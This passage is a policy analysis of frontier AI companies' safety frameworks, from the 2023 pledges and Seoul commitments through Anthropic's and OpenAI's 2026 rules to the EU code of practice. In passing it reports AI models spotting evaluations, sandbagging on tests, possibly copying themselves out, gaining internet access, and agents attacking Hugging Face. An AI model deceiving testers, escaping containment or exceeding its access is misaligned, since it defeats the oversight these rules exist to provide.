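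The pledges may mostly have recorded what the first signatories already did. Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average and those that signed in September scored 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges fitted the first group's ordinary business better. But nobody had scored the companies before they signed, so the study cannot show whether any of them changed their practices.

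### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced a more specific pledge, under which each signatory would publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the 16 signatories included China's Zhipu and the United Arab Emirates' G42 as well as the largest American developers.

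Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and to explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds. If it could not, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company also promised to publicly disclose any later change to its approach and give its reasons.

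The companies chose their own thresholds, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate", and the text contained no penalties. It largely recorded what the leading companies were already doing. Anthropic had published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed with similar documents.

Most of the other signatories had to write new frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. The Seoul deadline probably prompted several of these, although the EU was drafting its own code in the same months.

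### How a framework works

Most frameworks have an if-then structure. The company names a capability that would make a model dangerous and tests its models for it. If a model has the capability, or the company cannot rule it out, the company adds safeguards. Many frameworks also describe when the company would hold a model back because the safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. For models above that threshold, it uses classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous questions and answers. It lets only trusted users bypass them and guards the model weights more closely against theft.

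These clauses have affected what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the protections on new models in 2025, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

However, the tests often give no clear answer. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, which means it can no longer argue that the risk is low but does not show that the risk is high. A longer laboratory trial it supported was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), so a company could miss a dangerous capability.

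### What the companies promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation SaferAI, scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria to assess how much they commit companies to. Six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published a framework.

The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas. One criterion is whether the company defines the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Companies receive a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and a firm commitment ("we will") scores higher than a tentative one ("we may consider").

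Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, and OpenAI came second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best score on every criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median company | Highest-scoring company | Best promises combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and describing risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
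| Setting limits and measuring risk | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

### A code made only of existing promises

If a code required every company to match the best promise that any of the 12 had made on each criterion, a company that complied would score 54%. To reach that score, Anthropic would have to gain 20 percentage points, the median company would have to triple its score, and Cohere would have to raise its score almost sevenfold.

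Governance shows why even the leaders would have to change. The table gives the scores for six of the criteria in that area.

| Promise | Best score | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive responsible for risk | 75% (Anthropic) | 75% | 0% |
| A committee of managers responsible for risk | 90% (G42) | 0% | 0% |
| A standing group that advises on risk | 90% (OpenAI) | 10% | 90% |
| Oversight by a committee of the board | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) | 25% | 90% |
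| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | 25% | 0% |
| Outside audit | 90% (G42) | 75% | 50% |

Anthropic would need a standing advisory group like OpenAI's, and OpenAI would need a risk officer like Anthropic's. Both would need something like the committee at G42, a much smaller developer. How SaferAI scored and weighted its criteria affects the size of these gaps, but not whether the companies would need to change.

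On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues considered most advanced. Those five could learn from the others, but smaller developers may also make more ambitious promises because fewer people press them to follow through.

Such a code would still leave large gaps. No company scored above 10% on promising to look for previously unknown kinds of risk, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. The median score for safeguards against losing control of an AI system was 6%. A code that covered these subjects properly would have to ask for things that no company had promised.

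### What the scores leave out

The study scores only what companies wrote, so a careful company that says little scores badly, while one that promises a lot scores well even if it does little. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without publishing the test results it had said in its framework that it would share.

The choice of evidence can also change the ranking. Meta's framework scored 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%, because Meta described its threat scenarios in more detail and Google DeepMind more often left itself discretion. AI Lab Watch, a website that also considers evidence outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

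The criteria come from people connected to SaferAI. Stelling and colleagues adapted them from a paper on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and that paper's lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the study. They describe the criteria as an aspirational benchmark, so 18% is a score against their ideal rather than an agreed standard. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind all 780 scores so that others can check it.

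### How companies lower their own baseline

A code that matches companies' promises when it is drafted may require more than they promise a year later, because companies revise their frameworks whenever they choose. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised theirs while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both companies' scores fell.

xAI's draft safety framework of February 2025 promised that outside experts would test its safeguards and that the company would notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases. Under the August version, xAI only "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications and "may" notify the authorities. The August version also dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

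Google DeepMind's earlier safety framework defined one threshold partly by whether a model could double the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress. The new version refers only to "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates. It also replaces the names of three internal councils that could review decisions with "appropriate governance function".

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the change to less specific wording, although both companies had promised at Seoul to explain such changes in public. Less specific wording does not prove that a company became less careful, and some of the original commitments may have been badly designed.

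Other clauses let a company relax its standards if its competitors do. Google DeepMind's revised framework lets it justify releasing a model partly because the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so Meta's model could fall outside the threshold if a rival released an equally dangerous one.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, defends such flexibility by arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. The danger is that each company will treat a competitor's lower standard as a reason to lower its own. TikTok's condition for keeping its fact-checking commitments carried the same danger.

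### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic had a similar clause. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version, in 2024, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. Outside these exceptions, the company publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

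Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still commits to its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing its model weights, which the old policy had required at a later stage, is now only a recommendation for the industry.

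Anthropic now decides whether to delay a model largely based on what its competitors do. The commitments in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) mainly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
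- If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay if it has to.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

These commitments don't cover a close race against careless competitors, the case that most worries Anthropic. The company says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances too, but does not promise one.

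Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. It argued that if it stopped development while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research. It also said that its tests had not produced evidence clear enough to persuade other companies or governments to act, and that American politics had turned against regulation. It added that some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve, citing a report by the research institute RAND that found security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have kept its old structure by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

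Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe another problem with the old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. They first reacted negatively to the rewrite, but came to think an honest account of the constraints was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They had already doubted that the company would pause. They still worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will copy the weaker commitments without the new disclosures.

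Anthropic's disclosures are substantial. Every three to six months it must publish a report on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on how Anthropic's risks compare with those of competitors, its board and an independent trust must approve the report. Outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if a "highly capable" model is involved and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework".

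Anthropic rewrote its safety framework mainly because it feared falling behind if it paused alone. That fear is also an argument for a code that binds everyone, and the company says its recommendations would work best if outside bodies enforced them on all the leading developers.

### OpenAI's containment and review rules

OpenAI tightened its rules in the same year. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gave two reasons for stronger controls. One was an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TechSpot described the incident as an attack by OpenAI's own agents. The other reason was early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking in OpenAI's framework.

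OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run of such training stayed on hold. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, it also began halting any process that set off a security alert unless staff could confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

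A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI set out its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to look for ways out of the containment. Once someone orders a halt, a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds. Staff must also make a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the model is safe enough. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to employee use and another before release.

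Some of these rules are specific enough for an inspector to check, unlike the vague language of most frameworks. But OpenAI wrote them, applies them and can change them. Its pauses also show how far a company's conduct can differ from its written policy. OpenAI twice stopped training, while Anthropic dropped a promise to pause that it had never had to act on. SaferAI's method would lower Anthropic's score for dropping the promise but would not raise OpenAI's for stopping.

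Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep a separate document on legal compliance. Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025. OpenAI (2026) published one in May that explains how its practices fit California's rules and the EU code, and said its main framework also includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. A company can therefore cut its voluntary promises without changing the document it shows regulators, although some US states now require companies to follow their own frameworks.

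### The Paris Call

The newest pledge is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They did not agree on deadlines or on common limits on risk.

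The Call is not legally binding, and companies can decide when testing is appropriate. In some respects it commits them to less than the Seoul commitments, which had a deadline and required each company to set thresholds and hold back a model it could not make safe. The promise to share alerts may add more to what companies already do, because Wang and colleagues found public evidence that a company belonged to a forum for sharing information about risks for only seven of the 16 White House signatories.

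Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, but both had signed pledges at Seoul in 2024. If drafters took the Call as their baseline, they would be asking Google and Meta for less than the two companies had already promised.

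## The EU code for general-purpose AI: what the text demands beyond current practice

Companies keep rewriting their safety promises, so a code that copied one year's promises would soon be out of date. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU code, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, partly avoids this problem. On many subjects it requires signatories to use methods at least as good as the best available at the time, without naming a particular method.

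The European Commission notes that the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies. It is fairer to compare the chapter with what those companies already do than with practice across the AI industry, because almost any safety rule would look ambitious by that wider standard. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text and the experts' statement.

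### Three levels of practice

Three terms in the chapter's glossary determine how much each measure demands. *Best practice* is what the leading providers themselves accept, and the *state of the art* is a higher standard. *Appropriate* means suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether a company achieves this through best practice, the state of the art or something newer than either.

Suppose the leading developers all test a model's hacking ability with a set of puzzles and agree that these are the best tests they have, which makes the puzzles best practice. A university laboratory then shows that a model can break into a realistic company network given professional tools and several days, although its puzzle scores suggested it couldn't. The laboratory's method becomes the state of the art, even if no developer has adopted it. A developer required to use the state of the art would have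 to switch to that method, while one required only to do what is appropriate could keep the puzzles, provided they are good enough to establish how dangerous the model is.

Something similar has happened with hacking puzzles. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares the safety practices of nine AI companies, Anthropic admits that the latest models have solved nearly all such tests and says it is looking for new ones.

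The chapter also often uses the word "adequate", for which the glossary has no definition.

### The ten commitments

Signatories make ten commitments. The right-hand column gives the standard that the chapter sets for each.

| Commitment | Main requirements | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Write a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year | State of the art |
| 2. Identifying risks | Consider the four specified risks, look for others and write scenarios for each | Appropriate scenarios |
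| 3. Analysing risks | Test the model, work out how it could cause harm, estimate how likely and severe the harm is, and monitor the model after release | At least state of the art, except for monitoring (appropriate) |
| 4. Accepting risks | Set risk tiers and proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Appropriate tiers, with an appropriate safety margin |
| 5. Safety measures | Make the model hard to misuse, even when people try to defeat its safeguards | Appropriate |
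| 6. Security | Protect the model from theft and unauthorised access | Adequate |
| 7. Model Reports | Explain to the AI Office, before release, why the model's risks are acceptable | Listed contents |
| 8. Responsibility | Decide who manages, oversees and checks risk, and give them resources | Appropriate resources |
| 9. Serious incidents | Report them to the AI Office | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days |
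| 10. Documentation | Keep records, and publish summaries where necessary | Listed contents |

Under Commitments 2 to 6, a company identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process.

The code sets its strictest standard for measurement. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to test a model, to model and estimate its risks, and to check whether their safeguards work. The safeguards themselves need only be appropriate. This may be partly because a weak model needs lighter safeguards than a dangerous one, but a company can't know which it has without a good test.

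Recital (a) narrows the gap by expecting that appropriate measures will often have to reach at least the state of the art. The only exception is where a company can conclusively rule out systemic risk by less advanced means. The recital guides how the commitments are interpreted and creates no separate duty, but the AI Office can cite it against a company that chose an easier method and cannot show that it was enough.

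Some duties don't depend on any of these terms. A signatory must report serious incidents involving its model within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. Henry Papadatos, writing in AI Frontiers, counted incident reporting among the areas where the code went beyond what companies were doing in July 2025.

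### A standard that can rise without a new text

The chapter's demands can rise without an amendment because they refer to the state of the art. If a company publishes a better way to discover a model's hidden abilities, the method becomes part of the state of the art, and every other signatory has to match it in its next full assessment. Once they all accept the method, it becomes best practice, and the state of the art then means whatever improves on it.

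Several provisions help the code's demands rise as safety methods improve. Recital (f) encourages signatories to advance the state of the art. They must keep their frameworks up to that standard and, if the AI Office asks, justify relying on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method. They must also update a Model Report when something materially weakens the case that the model's risks are acceptable. The chapter's examples include a material improvement in testing methods, so a new test could reopen the case for a model that has already been released.

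The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations raised its standards in a similar way, by grading plants more strictly as the industry improved. Its inspectors visited every plant and decided what counted as excellent. For AI, only the AI Office is in a comparable position, because it receives every signatory's unredacted reports. But in July 2025 the experts who led the code's drafting warned that nobody there was responsible for following frontier AI developments and considering what they meant for the Office's work. They recommended a foresight unit to do this.

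The main weakness is that the companies largely decide what counts as the frontier. Best practice is by definition what they accept. The state of the art also includes work by universities and government institutes, but many testing methods need access to a model's inner workings or to a version without safeguards, which only its developer can give. A company that prefers a low standard also has a reason not to publish a new method, because doing so would raise the standard that it and every other company must meet.

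The standard can also fall. In a human uplift trial, researchers give some people an AI model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well the two groups perform a task such as laboratory work relevant to biological weapons. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7. OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised trial since it released GPT-5, and the Future of Life Institute found none for any of the nine flagship models it examined in 2026.

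The leading companies have stopped running uplift studies, which lowered the standard if "state of the art" means whatever those companies currently do. If it means the best known method, a signatory that skips these trials still needs a reason. Anthropic's reason is that it finds them too slow to keep up with new models. The glossary's word "forefront" favours the second, stricter reading, but the chapter lists uplift studies only as an example of a testing method, so no signatory has to run one.

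The group that defines best practice may also grow, and a hundred companies might not agree on the same best practice as ten leading ones. The experts who led the drafting cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced models.

### What was already common

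Most of the chapter's subjects had precedents in company documents. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, the Oxford study of the third draft, found relevant passages in at least five companies' documents for the majority of measures. The Future of Life Institute's tables allow a closer check because they compare company documents with the code's final requirements. They cover evidence up to 3 June 2026, including a survey that five of the nine companies answered.

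The table below shows which of the nine had documented each practice, taking tests and outside evaluation from the reports on their flagship models.

| Practice | Companies | Which |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | 5 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
| Tests for help with biological or chemical weapons | 5 | The same five |
| Tests for hacking ability | 5 | The same five |
| Some account of how testers brought out the model's abilities | 5 | The same five |
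| Tests of whether the model could automate AI research | 4 | All of these except xAI |
| Testing by outsiders before release | 4 | All of these except xAI |
| Tests for manipulation | 3 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and, in part, xAI |
| A regular outside check that the company follows its framework | 1 | Anthropic |
| A dedicated senior risk officer | 1 | Anthropic |

The duty to write a framework and report on each model mostly matches what the five companies at the top of the table were already doing. It would require much more of Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, which had no public framework.

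The code goes further beyond current practice in what the documents must contain than in requiring companies to produce them. In its framework, a company must forecast when it expects to build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. Each update must include a changelog that gives reasons for the changes. This rule would have required xAI and Google DeepMind to explain the changes they made to their frameworks in 2025 without giving reasons.

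A Model Report must explain the conditions under which the case for the model's safety would no longer hold, and describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see what the model did. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The company must publish a summary only where doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

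In July 2025, Papadatos considered even the summaries a significant improvement. Companies were publishing model reports inconsistently, and many of those reports left out safety tests entirely.

Manipulation is the least established of the four risks that every signatory must assess. By 2026 Anthropic's compliance framework had tiers for all four, but OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 mentioned no tests for manipulation. OpenAI has signed the code, so it would need to test for manipulation or show that its earlier assessments still hold.

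### What some companies did

Elicitation, which means bringing out everything a model can do, has spread since the code appeared. Testers might give the model tools, let it make many attempts at a task, or use a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse dangerous requests. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that three of eight companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) described such methods for their flagship models. In 2026 Meta described them in detail, and xAI mentioned using versions without safeguards.

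Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation. Testers must be at least as skilled as the attackers the company is worried about, and must give the model at least the tools it will have in normal use. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a test.

Risk modelling means specifying the steps by which a model could lead to harm. Papadatos said companies often overlook it, although it should determine which tests and safeguards they need. By 2026 all five published frameworks mentioned it in some form, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not explain their methods, and xAI applied it only to biological and chemical weapons. The code requires signatories to do it for every systemic risk they identify, using state-of-the-art methods.

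The chapter is unusually specific about security. Appendix 4 calls for a register of every device that stores unreleased model weights, strong encryption, background checks on staff who could reach the weights, and a review at least every six months of who has access. A company may replace a listed control if its alternative achieves the same objective. The appendix also treats the AI model as a possible insider threat, so signatories must isolate models to reduce the risk that one copies itself to outside systems.

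Outsiders can hardly tell how many companies already do this. The Future of Life Institute does not grade companies on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose enough about it. The companies' frameworks show only their goals. Google DeepMind, for example, matches its capability thresholds to RAND's security levels.

### Outside evaluation, step by step

Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have independent outsiders test their models, as well as testing in-house. Suppose a signatory is about to release a model that is better than its predecessor at biology, hacking and working without supervision, but no more persuasive.

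1. The company looks for exemptions. On manipulation the model is "similarly safe or safer" than its predecessor, so the company does not need outside evaluators for that risk.
2. It searches for evaluators for the other three risks. The chapter's example of a sufficient search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, and proper information security.
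3. It finds evaluators for biology and hacking but none for loss of control. It may still release the model, but it must count the missing evidence as extra uncertainty when it decides whether that risk is acceptable.
4. It gives the evaluators what they need, including computing power, past test results and, as appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.
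5. In its Model Report, the company explains why it chose these evaluators and why it has none for loss of control. It attaches any reports they have written, as far as confidentiality allows.

A company that ran the search for evaluators and then the tests, at twenty business days each, would need at least eight weeks before release, though one with regular evaluators could skip the search.

Current practice falls short of the 20 business days that the chapter gives as an example of an appropriate period. The Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest continuous access they had given any outside evaluator before release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both answered more than two weeks but no more than three, or at most about 15 business days. Google DeepMind had given longer access to an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a maximum of between three and five weeks, according to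 the Future of Life Institute in late 2025. Because the 20 days are only an example, a company could defend a shorter period for a familiar test.

Companies also differ in which risks their outside evaluators cover. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind named three outside evaluators, who together covered all four of the code's specified risks. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic named only the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested hacking ability and misaligned behaviour. Appendix 3.5 would also require Anthropic to find outside evaluators for weapons and manipulation, unless an exemption applied.

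The chapter's definition of independence could exclude some current evaluators. An independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. OpenAI told the institute that the British and American government institutes and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had no financial ties to it. It pays some of its other evaluators, and Google DeepMind also pays evaluators for their time. Both companies say that payment never depends on the results. An evaluator with many clients probably doesn't depend on any one of them, but one that earns most of its income from a single AI company would be hard to call independent.

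The exemption for a failed search is easier to abuse. The chapter does not specify what terms a company must offer evaluators, so a company that allowed them very little time, or insisted on approving everything they published, might receive no suitable applications. The AI Office would see the company's explanation and could ask about the terms, but only after the company had decided to go ahead.

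The duty continues after release, when Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. Under OpenAI's current terms, evaluators can publish freely about a released model but need the company's approval to publish pre-release results.

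### What almost no company did

Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Papadatos considered this a major advance, because companies typically compared test results with capability thresholds. Such comparisons show what a model can do, but not how likely someone is to use it to cause a disaster.

The chapter makes the duty easier to meet than it sounds, because an estimate may be either a number or a label such as "moderate" or "critical". Some companies were already using such labels in 2026. Meta rated the hacking risk from its Muse Spark model "moderate", and Anthropic called the overall alignment risk from Opus 4.7 "very low". A signatory would still have to reach its label by state-of-the-art methods and justify it to the AI Office, so how demanding the duty is depends largely on how closely officials examine the reasoning.

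Measure 4.1 requires companies to explain in advance why their limits keep risk acceptable, and to add a safety margin. The margin has to allow for abilities that testers missed, improvements after the test, and safeguards that fail. Google DeepMind does something similar by setting its alert thresholds slightly below the capability levels that worry it, and Anthropic's compliance framework mentions safety margins. Engineers have long used such margins for bridges and aircraft, but nobody has established how large one should be for an AI model.

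Measure 8.1 covers who is responsible for risk. A company can satisfy it in its own way, but the chapter describes one arrangement that is sufficient. Under that arrangement, a board committee oversees risk, and the executives who run research and products are responsible for managing the risks they create. Another executive, who has no responsibility for research or products, monitors how those risks are managed, and an internal auditor or similar person reports to the board on whether the system works.

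Few companies come close to this arrangement. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves decisions on developing and releasing models, but its policy describes the officer as "a designated member of staff" rather than a member of the company's management body. OpenAI's safety advisers can only make recommendations, which its leadership may overrule. Google DeepMind's framework does not name a risk executive. Meta's Chief AI Officer supervises risk assessment and approves releases. If that person also leads AI development, as the title suggests, Meta has combined the jobs that the chapter's safe route separates.

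Measure 4.2 allows signatories to develop, sell or use a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. When it was drafted, this was close to what companies had promised in Seoul in 2024, but it has since become more demanding by comparison. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Measure 4.2 makes no exception for competitors' behaviour. A signatory could try to write one into its definition of acceptable risk, but it would have to convince the AI Office that a risk becomes acceptable because a rival is also taking it.

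### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

A company does not have to repeat all its work for a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. The older model is the "safe reference model". The new one qualifies for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
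- The company has no other reason to think that the risk has materially increased.

A model that qualifies for a given risk needs no outside evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If it qualifies for every risk, the company also doesn't have to publish a summary or update its Model Report every six months.

This makes sense for families of models. Siméon Campos, whose work on risk management underlies SaferAI's scores, gives the example of a company that trains large, medium and small versions of a model together, as Anthropic does with Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company can show that the largest is safe and gives the others similar safeguards, it would learn little from testing the others as thoroughly. Even so, he called the clause "pretty broad ranging" in his talk *The EU Code of Practice*.

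One weak point of the exemption is that any model on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the chapter's assessment, provided that the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The drafters' examples of advanced models at that time were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This matters less each year for the leading companies, because their new flagships are far more capable than those models. A company a year or two behind could rely on the exemption for longer.

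The other weak point is gradual drift. Once the AI Office has the report on an exempt model, the chapter does not appear to stop the company from using that model as the reference for the next one. Each model could then be slightly more capable than the last, by too little to count, until the newest was well beyond anything that outsiders had tested. Companies must include a wide safety margin to allow for uncertainty, but a careful regulator would compare each new model with the last one that was fully assessed.

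If a reference model turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. The newer model can stay on the market in the meantime, unless its own risks are no longer acceptable.

### Limits that companies set for themselves

The chapter requires signatories to set limits but mostly lets them choose where. Risk tiers for the four specified risks must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and there must be at least one tier that the model has not reached. The last condition prevents a company from running out of limits, but a tier far above the model's current capabilities would satisfy it.

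Companies differ widely in how much harm they consider serious enough to plan for. Anthropic's compliance framework sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths in a single incident or a billion dollars of damage. xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or a billion dollars, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. None of the three companies states how small the chance of such harm has to be.

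Papadatos contrasts this with American aviation, where the regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. He would like future rules to set explicit limits on AI risk too, but accepts that this is difficult while companies know so little about how to measure it. Regulators can calculate how often aircraft fail from decades of flight records, but no comparable records exist for AI-assisted attacks.

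Security works in a similar way. Each signatory defines a Security Goal that specifies the attackers it means to keep out, but the chapter sets a minimum. The company must plan for a group about as capable as ten experienced professionals who start without access and spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It must also plan for insiders and "other expected threat actors". The list does not name hostile states, so a company must include them only if it judges that they are likely to attack.

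A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Protecting the weaker model would achieve little, because an attacker could use the stronger one instead. The exemption also means that a company can reduce its competitors' security obligations by publishing the weights of a powerful model.

### Internal use

Developers use their most advanced models themselves, often before anyone else can, and increasingly to build the next ones. Papadatos points out that the AI Act regulates only models that a company places on the EU market, so the code does not cover a model that never leaves the company. He considers this a crucial gap, because a loss of control could begin inside a company.

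The code's safety and security chapter covers models that companies use themselves as well as those they release. Signatories must take account of models they are "developing, making available on the market, and/or using", and the glossary defines use to include use by the signatory itself. They commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to proceeding with its development or use only if the risks are acceptable. A Model Report must also describe how the company has used the model to develop, supervise or test other models.

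These passages can be reconciled with Papadatos's reading. When a company intends to sell a model, the chapter covers its internal use beforehand, but requires only lighter tests during that period, at points the company chooses. The full assessment, with outside evaluators, is due before the model goes on the market. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing its models only after broad internal use had begun, which is compatible with that timetable. A model that the company only ever uses internally needs no Model Report, but if it helped to build a later model, the report on the later model would have to mention it.

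Company policies on internal use also vary. Google DeepMind's framework extends its safeguards against misaligned models to high-risk internal uses, and OpenAI's requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its highest threshold. Anthropic's compliance framework mainly covers models it releases. It also covers some internal uses, but leaves others to separate procedures that the company was still developing in March 2026.

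## How drafting and the search for signatures changed the EU code

The Safety and Security chapter went through three public drafts before the European Commission published the final text. Drafters weakened some of its demands and strengthened others. AI companies did not write the code, but they could refuse to sign it, which gave them some power over drafters and officials who wanted it to succeed.

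### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

Platforms and advertisers wrote the EU's first disinformation code themselves. For the AI code, the AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups, and nine of them wrote the Safety and Security chapter. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists expertise and having no financial interests among the reasons for choosing them. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society joined the process. The opening consultation received 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts received 354 and 336.

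The European Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024 and the second only five weeks later. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the experts warned that a provision might be unchanged only because they had not got to it yet. The third draft followed on 11 March 2025. The final text was due on 2 May but appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect.

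The companies that build the models had more chances than others to make their case. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, describe workshops that admitted only those companies. They consider the workshops understandable, because the companies would have to carry out the measures, but note that civil society had no equivalent. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which took part in the drafting.

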